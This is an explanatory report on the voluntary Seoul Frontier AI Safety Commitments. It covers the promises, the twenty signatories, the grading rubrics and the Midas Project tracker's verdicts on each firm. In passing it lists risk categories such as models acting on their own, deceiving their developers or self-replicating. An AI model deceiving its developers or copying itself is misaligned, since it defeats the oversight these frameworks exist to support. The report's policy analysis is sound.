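# Grading the Seoul AI safety signatories, from frontier laboratories to firms without a frontier model

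## Who signed the Seoul commitments, and what did they promise?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary agreement under which twenty AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks for preventing severe harm from their most advanced models. Each framework was to explain how the firm assesses severe risks, what limits it sets and what it will do if it reaches them. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced the agreement on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. Sixteen organisations signed that day, and four more had joined by 7 February 2025. The deadline for publishing the frameworks was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

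The signatories were in very different businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to the models they train, while Samsung sells phones and chips, IBM sells software and consulting, and Naver runs a South Korean search engine. This breadth was part of the aim. In the UK government's press release for the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many leading firms from so many regions to agree to "the same commitments on AI safety". Watchdogs later graded these firms against common checklists, and most of the difficulties they met arose because every firm had signed the same text.

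METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the month of the summit. The other thirteen of the sixteen original signatories were promising to write their first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the if-then rules that these frameworks usually follow. The firm names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close, the firm tightens security and restricts what users can do with the model. If it cannot do so well enough, it stops developing or deploying the model.

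The Seoul commitments are sometimes confused with the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which fourteen companies, including Samsung, Naver, Google and IBM, signed on 22 May. TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* reported on both. The pledge's signatories promised in general terms to "minimise risks" and to help socially vulnerable people through AI. The graders discussed below used other texts, not this pledge.

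### The eight paragraphs

The commitments are short, with eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. In plain words, the signatories promised the following.

Outcome 1, identifying and managing risk:

- **I.** Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work, and it should take account of outside evaluations where appropriate.
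- **II.** Set thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the firm reduced it. Check whether a model has crossed them and how near it is. Explain how the firm chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including the home government where appropriate.
- **III.** Explain which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds and how the firm will put them in place. The examples given are changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which anyone who holds them can run).
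- **IV.** Lay down in advance what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The firm carries on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. In the extreme case, it does not develop or release the model at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all of this, and both follow and contribute to emerging standards and science.

Outcome 2, accountability:

- **VI.** Stick to paragraphs I to V, by building internal governance and assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources.

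Outcome 3, transparency:

- **VII.** Tell the public how the firm is carrying out I to VI, except where that would raise risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as the home government, as appropriate.
- **VIII.** Explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the firm's risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

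Paragraph IV is the strongest of the eight because it contains a promise to stop. But it depends on thresholds that each firm sets for itself under paragraph II. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of these thresholds. A footnote lets a firm define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. The footnote's only firm requirement is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A firm can therefore satisfy paragraph II with a lax threshold, provided the threshold is clear enough to check.

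The wording elsewhere is looser. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and the signatory decides what is appropriate. On a plain reading of paragraph VIII, a firm that involves no outsiders complies if it says so. Paragraph V is hard to fail, because any spending on safety research counts as investment. Signatories may also change their approach later, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. All the promises cover only "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which matters a good deal for the smaller signatories.

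### The list of good practices

Alongside the numbered paragraphs, the signatories affirmed that they would follow eight existing "best practices". They would:

- test models for severe and novel threats by attacking them, with their own staff and with outsiders (red-teaming);
- work toward sharing information;
- guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
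- help users tell whether AI generated a sound or an image;
- publish what a model can do, where it falls short and what people should and should not use it for;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

The Seoul list of good practices follows, item by item and in the same order, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American and other AI firms in 2023. Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had already made those commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The new commitments were in paragraphs I to VIII, which include the promise to publish a safety framework. A firm could therefore follow every good practice on the list and still break its main promise by publishing no framework.

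### The twenty signatories

The table gives each firm's position in May 2024, with a model and release date for each entry, because several positions have changed since. "Weights published" means the firm had let outsiders download the trained parameters of at least one of its own language models.

| Signatory | Home | Main business, May 2024 | Own general-purpose model | Weights published by May 2024 |
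|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreed May 2024* | | | | |
| Amazon | US | Online retail, cloud computing | Titan (2023) | No, not for Titan |
| Anthropic | US | AI models | Claude 3 (Mar 2024) | No |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses | Command R (Mar 2024) | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| G42 | UAE | AI and cloud services | Jais (Aug 2023), with partners | Yes |
| Google | US | Search, advertising, cloud | Gemini 1.5 (Feb 2024) | Only the smaller Gemma (Feb 2024) |
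| IBM | US | Business software, consulting | Granite (Sep 2023) | Yes, Granite code models (May 2024) |
| Inflection AI | US | Chatbot, moving to business AI | Inflection-2.5 (Mar 2024) | No |
| Meta | US | Social media | Llama 3 (Apr 2024) | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Software, cloud computing | Phi-3 (Apr 2024) | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | AI models | Mistral Large (Feb 2024) | Yes, Mixtral 8x22B (Apr 2024), but not Large |
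| Naver | South Korea | Search and internet services | HyperCLOVA X (Aug 2023) | No |
| OpenAI | US | AI models, ChatGPT | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not for GPT-4 or GPT-4o |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Consumer electronics, chips | Gauss (Nov 2023) | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Research institute in Abu Dhabi | Falcon 2 (May 2024) | Yes |
| xAI | US | AI models | Grok-1.5 (Mar 2024) | Yes, the older Grok-1 (Mar 2024) |
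| Zhipu.ai | China | AI models | GLM-4 (Jan 2024) | Yes, the smaller ChatGLM3-6B (Oct 2023) |
| *Joined by February 2025* | | | | |
| 01.ai | China | AI models | Yi (Nov 2023) | Yes |
| Magic | US | AI for writing code | LTM-1 (Jun 2023), for code | No |
| MiniMax | China | Chatbots, AI models | abab 6.5 (Apr 2024) | No; first in Jan 2025 |
| Nvidia | US | Chips for AI | Nemotron-3 8B (Nov 2023) | Yes |

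The UK government added the last four signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, in an update to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That left little time to write a framework from scratch, although Magic had already published one in July 2024. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the additions raised the number of Chinese firms from one to three. It described 01.ai as a specialist in open-source language models and Nvidia as principally a hardware developer.

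Every signatory had trained a language model of some sort, including Samsung and Nvidia. They differed mainly in how strong their models were and how much of their business depended on them. OpenAI's models are its product, while Samsung earns its money from devices and chips, and its Gauss model was a sideline. A framework written for one company is unlikely to suit the other.

The signatories also do not divide neatly by release policy. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute presented openness as a principle. In the press release, Meta's Nick Clegg spoke of "democratizing access" through Llama 3, and the institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said it was committed to open-sourcing its large language models. Anthropic kept all its models closed. Google, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu released some models openly but kept their strongest closed. Firms also changed their policies over time.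 OpenAI, for example, published the weights of two new language models in August 2025.

### Why outsiders wrote rubrics

The commitments provide no way to determine whether a signatory such as Naver has kept its word. They assign no institution to check compliance and set no penalty for failure, and paragraph VI leaves adherence to each firm's internal governance. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

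At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments and said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

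Outsiders used a rubric in place of an inspector. A rubric is a written list of criteria with rules for awarding points or a verdict on each. The rules matter more than the list because they are meant to ensure that two people who read the same documents give roughly the same mark, and that a firm can see why it lost points.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned vague promises into a rubric. They found that the White House commitments gave no decidable criteria for whether a company had done enough, so they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the original. The seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.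 A company scored one point on a question if its own public documents supported a yes, and zero if the team found no such evidence. A company could therefore do the work without publicizing it and score zero, and the team conceded that the companies had mostly never promised to publish proof. The Seoul signatories have less excuse for not publishing evidence, because they promised public transparency in paragraph VII.

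Yes-or-no questions require little judgment from the grader, but they don't measure whether a threshold is a good one. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, written between the Seoul and Paris summits, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI instead proposed grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria. Credibility, for example, concerns how likely a framework would be to keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and external scrutiny concerns whether third parties examine the framework. The researchers hoped that public grades would push firms to compete on safety and expose "safety washing", their term for claiming that a framework is better than it is. They acknowledged that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that different graders may give different marks, and that all seven count equally although they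 are unlikely to be equally important.

The rest of this report refers repeatedly to four graders. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, built a Seoul Commitment Tracker, which its February 2025 press release describes as a check on whether the sixteen original signatories followed through (The Midas Project, 2025). SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) adapted these criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives companies letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, most recently in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored sixteen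 companies on the White House commitments. METR keeps a public index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but awards no grades.

Of these graders, only The Midas Project graded companies against the Seoul promise itself. SaferAI compares frameworks with the practice of mature high-risk industries. No signatory agreed to meet that standard, so a low SaferAI score does not prove that a company broke its promise.

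## Does the promise bind a firm that has no frontier model?

In February 2025 Samsung announced a five-page *AI Safety Framework* for AI that runs on consumer electronics. It contains nothing about frontier models, severe-risk thresholds or halting development. Whether Samsung broke its promise depends on what the promise requires of a signatory with no frontier model. It may require nothing until the firm builds one, or it may require a framework from every firm that signed. "Frontier" might also mean the best model that the firm itself has made, in which case every developer has a frontier model.

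### What the footnote covers

In a footnote to the commitments, which AGORA reproduces, the signatories define frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose AI that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models. They add that the commitments' references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

The added sentence matters most in paragraph IV, where the signatories promise, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy "a model or system at all". That phrase leaves out the word "frontier", but the footnote adds it. So Samsung never promised to hold back a weak model, however badly it behaved.

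The limit doesn't cover every promise, though. It applies to references to models and systems, and a few items on the list of good practices mention neither, such as working toward information sharing and helping users tell whether AI generated a sound or an image. Taken literally, these bind a signatory whatever it has trained. But the list opens by describing its contents as practices "related to frontier AI safety", so a firm could argue that the whole list is limited too. Paragraph VI, on governance and staffing, has little content for a firm that paragraphs I to V don't touch, because the signatories promise those things as a way of keeping to I to V.

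The definition also omits most of what a grader would need to apply it, including the test on which a model must match the leaders, how far behind it may be and the date of the comparison. Nobody has the job of deciding which firms qualify, so in practice each firm decides for itself.

### Doing things and publishing things

The commitments contain two sorts of duty, which apply differently to a firm like Samsung. Paragraphs I to IV mostly cover conduct towards a particular model: assessing it, checking it against thresholds, applying safeguards, and stopping if the safeguards fall short. A firm with no frontier model has nothing to assess or halt, and it is hard to see how anyone could accuse it of failing to do so.

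The duty to publish a framework is in the opening paragraph, outside the numbered list. The signatories undertake there to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France. A framework is a plan, and a firm can write one for a model it has not built, so the real disagreement is about the duty to publish.

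Paragraph I makes it slightly less clear which firms the promise binds. The signatories promise to assess risks before deployment and also, "as appropriate", before and during training. A developer cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained and tested it. A firm that waits to find out whether its new model is a frontier model before deciding how to assess one will have missed the assessments before and during training. So even if the promise requires nothing of a firm that is far behind, it must require something of a firm that is trying to catch up, some time before that firm succeeds.

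### Nothing is owed until the firm has a frontier model

The case that the promise doesn't bind a firm without a frontier model rests on one word in the opening paragraph. The framework is supposed to demonstrate how the firms have achieved "this", meaning the responsible development of frontier models, and a company that has never developed one has nothing to demonstrate. The footnote also supports this reading, since it was evidently meant to keep ordinary models out. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's closing announcement of the summit, gives some support too. It describes "leading AI developers" publishing frameworks on their frontier models, but it doesn't apply that phrase to all sixteen signatories by name.

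Under this reading Samsung broke no promise. Its framework for consumer devices was something extra.

This reading would exempt too many other firms. Taken strictly, "match or exceed" excludes a laboratory that trails the leader by a few months, which can hardly have been the intention of a summit about severe risks. Each firm would also decide for itself whether it was exempt, and outsiders could not distinguish a firm that publishes nothing because it has no frontier model from one that has one and prefers not to discuss it. If the reading is right, several of the sixteen original signatories had promised nothing that was due before Paris.

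### The framework is owed because the firm signed

The promise to publish has an unconditional deadline. The text lists the sixteen organisations by name and says that "the above organisations" make the undertaking. Everyone involved knew what Samsung and IBM sold, and the governments could have invited only firms at the frontier if they had wanted frameworks only from them.

The best outside evidence is the press release of 21 May, in which the UK government wrote that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" if they had not already done so. The word "each" is hard to reconcile with an exemption for half the list. METR seems to have understood the promise the same way. Its index of frameworks, in a copy from December 2025, lists twelve published policies and then names six signatories that had not yet published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation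 Institute and Zhipu AI. METR did not ask whether any of the six had a frontier model.

A firm well behind the leaders could still write a framework with substance. It could state that it has no frontier model, explain which test results would change that assessment, and describe what it would do before training any further. METR has written an example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which it offers as an illustration, not a recommendation.

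There are still two objections to relying on the press release. The companies signed the commitments, not the press release, so "each" is the government's interpretation of their promise. And even in the press release, the frameworks concern how the companies will measure the risks of "their frontier AI models", so the answer still depends on the footnote.

Samsung met the deadline but does badly here because its document isn't focused on severe risks, which is the one thing the signatories specified about the framework's subject. The document describes data governance, a four-phase red-teaming process, and tests for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability. If testers find a vulnerability, the development team considers remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one to deploy, and the evaluation team plans a second assessment. That is a sensible routine for a maker of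 phones and appliances. METR separates Samsung from both the publishers and the non-publishers, noting that it has published an on-device framework. METR includes a similar note for IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks.

Samsung's own account suggests that it may have announced its framework to fulfill a different promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. On its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung writes that it joined the pledge in May 2024, and that at Paris in February 2025 it "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", including by announcing its framework. It doesn't name the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in that account.

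The pledge asks for much less than the frontier commitments. In the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), companies promise to adopt internal governance and risk management policies that identify risks, feed test results back into development and respond to incidents. Samsung's framework fits that description quite well. But the promise to publish a framework and the Paris deadline, which Samsung met, come from the frontier commitments, not the pledge.

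Samsung would find it difficult to argue that it meant to commit only to the pledge. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, announced at the summit on the Tuesday that the company would join the international effort. The frontier commitments were made that day, and the pledge followed on the Wednesday. The pledge's signatories also recognised the frontier commitments and promised to work "in line with these initiatives". Eight of the fourteen original pledge companies signed both: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung.

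### "Frontier" means the firm's own best model

If each firm measured itself against its own most advanced model, no firm would be exempt and no ranking would be needed. This approach is realistic, because the White House had already used it.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, picked out this explicit targeting of frontier models as notable. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted as a drawback that the commitments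 left out every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems as well.

In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most of them had no model anywhere near as capable as GPT-4, so under the July scope they could have released model after model without ever having to red-team one. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The document gives no reason for the change, but it was probably made because the old wording would have required almost nothing of the newcomers.

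The wider scope came with weaker commitments. In July the companies had promised to give significant attention in red-teaming to a list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The September version kept the list but added the qualification "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also had a new introductory sentence recognising that companies' responsibilities depend on their role, and that risk management depends on what each system can do. Without these changes, a company improving a modest business chatbot would have had to examine whether the chatbot could copy itself.

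Even so, the September scope fits some companies poorly, because a firm's own best model is an odd standard for a company that barely makes models. Wang and colleagues compared the two scopes before scoring the companies, and concluded that commitments should target specific companies or a specific layer of the supply chain. They cited the promise of stronger security for model weights, which seemed inappropriate for firms that largely do not develop models.

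Samsung would fare worst under the own-best reading. The next Gauss model to outperform the last would need an assessment for severe risks, thresholds, and a plan for stopping. Samsung's framework requires a safety assessment of every AI model, which meets part of paragraph I. But it doesn't set the thresholds required by paragraph II, so it also lacks the process required by paragraph IV for when a model reaches them.

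However, this reading is weak as an interpretation of the Seoul text. The footnote refers to "the most advanced models" without limiting them to the firm's own. The drafters modelled their list of good practices on the White House commitments, so they must have had that document's wording about each company's own best model available, but they didn't use it. The Seoul definition is broader than the White House one of July 2023 in one respect, because it also counts models that only match the leaders as frontier.

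That leaves the first two readings, and the better answer is probably to apply each to part of the promise. The duties of conduct apply only once a firm has a frontier model, because the footnote allows no other reading. The duty to publish applies even to a firm without one, because it has a date and because outsiders can learn why a firm thinks the other duties don't apply to it only from a public statement. This is a judgement about an ambiguous text, and the grammar of the opening paragraph would support a signatory that disagreed.

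### Who was at the frontier, and for how long?

A firm's status can change without the firm doing anything. In July 2023 the White House counted Titan among the models that marked the industry frontier. By the Seoul summit ten months later, OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models, and few people would still have put Titan on that list. GPT-4o likewise was a frontier model on the day the companies signed, but under the footnote's wording it stopped being one once better models came out, although it was no safer than before.

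On the measures of the time, some well-regarded developers were already outside the definition when they signed. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was then the usual yardstick. By the developers' own figures, which are not perfectly comparable because each ran the test its own way, the positions were these:

| Model | Developer | Released | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 86.4% |
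| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | January 2024 | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 88.7% |

At the time of the summit, neither Mistral nor Zhipu had matched a model released fourteen months earlier. Under the apparent meaning of "match or exceed", neither firm had a frontier model, though both did if the phrase allows a gap of a few points. The footnote doesn't specify which reading applies. METR later listed both firms among the six that had published nothing.

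Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones do little to show how far a particular firm is from the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about one year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025, but it used different methods, so the two figures don't reliably show how much the gap narrowed. The estimates also describe the best open model from any developer, and some of the strongest came from companies that never signed at Seoul, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Mistral or Zhipu could trail by much longer, and the estimates don't apply to a signatory that kept its models closed, as Naver did in 2024. Even the October 2025 estimate is now old, since the ranking of leading models can change within three months.

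Naver built HyperCLOVA X primarily for Korean, and a model can be among the best in one language while trailing well behind in general ability. The definition of a frontier model requires ability across a "wide variety of tasks", not just strength in one language, so Naver probably fell outside it, but it published a framework anyway.

Samsung had no comparable score in 2024 because it kept Gauss for its own staff and products, so independent testers could not test it. A model built for those purposes is very unlikely to have matched GPT-4o, but that is an inference from Samsung's business, not a measurement. Samsung writes in its framework that it compares its models with reference models during testing. Publishing those comparisons would be enough to show that the duties of conduct don't yet apply to it.

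## What did the Seoul Commitment Tracker find, and why did six firms fail?

Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, published the Seoul Commitment Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the frameworks fell due. This online report card covered the sixteen companies that had signed in May 2024, but not the four that the UK government had added three days before the summit. Johnston applied the same test to Samsung and IBM as to OpenAI and Anthropic, in effect treating every signatory as owing a framework by that date, regardless of what it had built.

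Six of the sixteen signatories received an F. They almost certainly included one firm that had lost most of its staff before it signed and another that was raising hundreds of millions of euros to catch up with OpenAI.

### A verdict and a grade

Johnston judged two things about each company. The first was compliance, or whether the company had done what it promised. The Midas Project divided the promise into components and passed a company only if it had publicly fulfilled every one. A company with an excellent but unpublished internal policy would therefore fail.

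The Midas Project's press release described the promise as one to adopt "red line" risk evaluation policies for frontier models. This fairly summarizes the paragraphs on risk assessment, thresholds and halting. It omits the paragraphs on internal governance and the role of outsiders, which are easier to satisfy with a few vague sentences.

Johnston's second judgement was a letter grade for quality. Posting on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, he told readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on how good the commitments were as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. He asked for corrections and said he planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies.

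In February 2025 there was hardly any evidence of how companies carried out their policies. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had published their documents within the previous ten days or so, so Johnston could grade them only on the text. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working under their frameworks for more than a year, so he could also consider their conduct. Two companies could therefore both receive a C on quite different evidence.

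### The results

The Midas Project announced the results on 19 February. Ten of the sixteen companies had left at least one component unfulfilled. The highest grade was B-, which went to Anthropic, and six companies received F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, divides the ten into four companies that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

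The Midas Project named only three of the ten in its press release: Meta, xAI and Mistral. Readers can work out most of the rest from what each company had published by the deadline.

| Verdict | Number | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Fell short | 6 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Partly complied | 4 | Meta, xAI and two of the eight firms in the next row |
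| Fully complied | 6 | Six of these eight: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |

The first row is a safe inference. Exactly six of the original sixteen firms had no framework for severe risks when the deadline passed, and these are the six. They are almost certainly also the six that received an F. Anthropic was very probably one of the firms that fully complied, since it had the best grade.

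The three totals add up to sixteen, so Johnston gave every company an overall verdict of pass, partial pass or fail, and did not exempt firms without a frontier model on the ground that the promise didn't apply to them.

xAI's partial credit is easy to explain because its document was a draft, which the company said it would revise within three months. Meta's case is less obvious because it had published a finished framework. In a separate comment that month, Johnston objected to a clause in which Meta limited its security measures to what was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". He took this to mean that Meta would protect its models only if doing so was in its interest. He also objected to Google's warning in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. He asked whether policies with disclaimers like these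 fulfilled a commitment at all.

That question shows how much judgement the verdicts required. The Seoul text doesn't allow a signatory to drop its promises if competitors behave worse, but it leaves so much to what each firm thinks "appropriate" that a lawyer could defend nearly any escape clause. Another grader reading the same sixteen sets of documents could easily have moved a company or two between the table's second and third rows. The verdicts on Mistral and Zhipu could not have changed, because neither company had published anything to interpret.

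Even full compliance did not mean that a framework was good. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others for addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity, and models that act on their own or deceive their developers. In his own post, Johnston wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. Many supporters of frameworks had expected companies to compete on safety to attract talent and public trust, but Johnston saw little urgency to do so. Others hoped that companies would try out different practices and that governments could then write the best ones into law. Johnston thought most of the variety was in how vague a company could be while claiming to manage risk.

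### How the totals travelled, and how they aged

In its 2025 report, ITU cited the tracker's totals of six, four and six as evidence of "uneven corporate engagement", but left out the caution attached to the grades, the letter grades themselves and the companies' names. It also described all sixteen signatories, including Samsung, as "frontier-model developers". Anyone who knew the tracker only through ITU would reasonably conclude that six companies at the frontier of AI had ignored their promise, which is wrong for at least three of the six and arguably for all of them.

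Several verdicts also went out of date. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, well after its own deadline. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. A grader who checked only whether xAI had finalized its draft would have raised the company's mark without noticing that the final version was weaker in this respect.

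Anthropic earned its B- for a policy it has since replaced. Version 2.0, from October 2024, was in force in February 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists seven later versions, up to 3.4. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate in version 3.0, in February 2026. The Seoul commitments include a promise to stop in the extreme case, so anyone repeating the grading today would have to reassess Anthropic's compliance.

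The six F grades have held up better. In December 2025 METR listed twelve published frameworks, and none came from a firm in the first row of the table.

### IBM and Samsung published documents about something else

Samsung announced Gauss2, a successor to Gauss, in November 2024, and its staff used the models to write code and do office work. Samsung relied on Google's Gemini for several of the main AI features on its Galaxy S24 phones, launched in January 2024. Google, which had a framework, was therefore largely responsible for the severe risks of the most capable model on a Samsung phone. Samsung's framework for on-device AI was on time, but it contained nothing about severe risks, which is almost certainly why Samsung got an F.

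IBM's models were mostly small and openly available. The largest language model in its Granite 3.0 family, released in October 2024, had 8 billion parameters, while Meta had already published a model with 405 billion. IBM released Granite under a permissive licence, along with companion models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. It marketed Granite on cost and suitability for business tasks, and no one would have expected it to match GPT-4o.

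METR records that IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices instead of producing a framework. That fits a position the company had held for years. Its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. A company with that view will naturally write about review boards, documentation and customer controls rather than the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to train. IBM also sells such controls. The IBM documents that Wang and colleagues cite include a page for watsonx.governance, a product that helps customers manage their own AI systems.

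IBM may have real governance that suits its business, and its models may be nowhere near the danger that the Seoul text describes. But IBM did not make that case in a published framework, so outsiders have to infer its view of severe risk from the size of its models.

IBM has since accepted a related duty in Europe by signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. That duty covers only models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, which by default are those trained with very large amounts of computation. IBM's Granite models of 8 billion parameters are far below that threshold.

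### Inflection stopped competing

Of the six firms, Inflection AI came closest to the frontier and is the hardest to blame. In early March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, the model behind its chatbot Pi. By its own figures, the model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training computation. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. By the time Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May, it was therefore much smaller, had a new chief executive, Sean White, and was turning to software for businesses. In November 2024 White said that Inflection would no longer try to compete in building next-generation models.

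White didn't give this as a reason for missing the deadline, though it would have been a good one. A firm that has stopped training frontier models has no future models to set thresholds for. Inflection still had Inflection-2.5, but few people would have called that a frontier model by February 2025.

Wang and colleagues also list an earlier Inflection document, *Our policy on frontier safety*, from 2023, when the UK government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Its age alone would not disqualify it, since Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote their frameworks before Seoul, but METR counts Inflection as a firm that never published one. The people who ran Inflection when it issued the policy had left by the time new management signed the Seoul commitments.

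### The Technology Innovation Institute moved to smaller models

The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and publishes the weights of its Falcon models. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was then among the largest and strongest open models. The institute then released smaller models. Falcon 2, released the week before the Seoul summit, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion. Falcon-H1, released in 2025, reached 34 billion.

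The institute could reasonably argue that it no longer works at the frontier because it chooses to build efficient small models, but it did not make that argument in a framework. The acceptable use policy it attached to the Falcon licence lists what users may not do with the models, whereas a safety framework has to say what the developer will do before a release.

The institute can't easily blame a lack of local expertise or resources. G42, which is also based in Abu Dhabi and publishes open models, met the deadline. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, so outside help was available.

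### Mistral and Zhipu kept building

These two cases best fit the usual idea of a broken promise. Both companies sold access to general-purpose models, kept making stronger ones after they signed, and let the deadline pass without a framework.

In June 2024, weeks after the summit, Mistral raised €600 million. In July it released Mistral Large 2 and published the weights for research use. By Mistral's own figures, the model scored 84% on MMLU, up from 81.2% for its predecessor. Mistral was still behind GPT-4 on that benchmark, but it was trying to reach the frontier and was not far from it.

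METR does not record a reason for Mistral's silence. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued that the law should regulate products and not the general models on which developers build them. On this view, a firm that turns a model into a medical tool should answer for that tool. But Mistral then signed the Seoul commitments, which assume that the developer of the underlying model must assess it for severe harm before anyone builds on it. If Mensch's view explains the missing framework, it would have been a reason not to sign.

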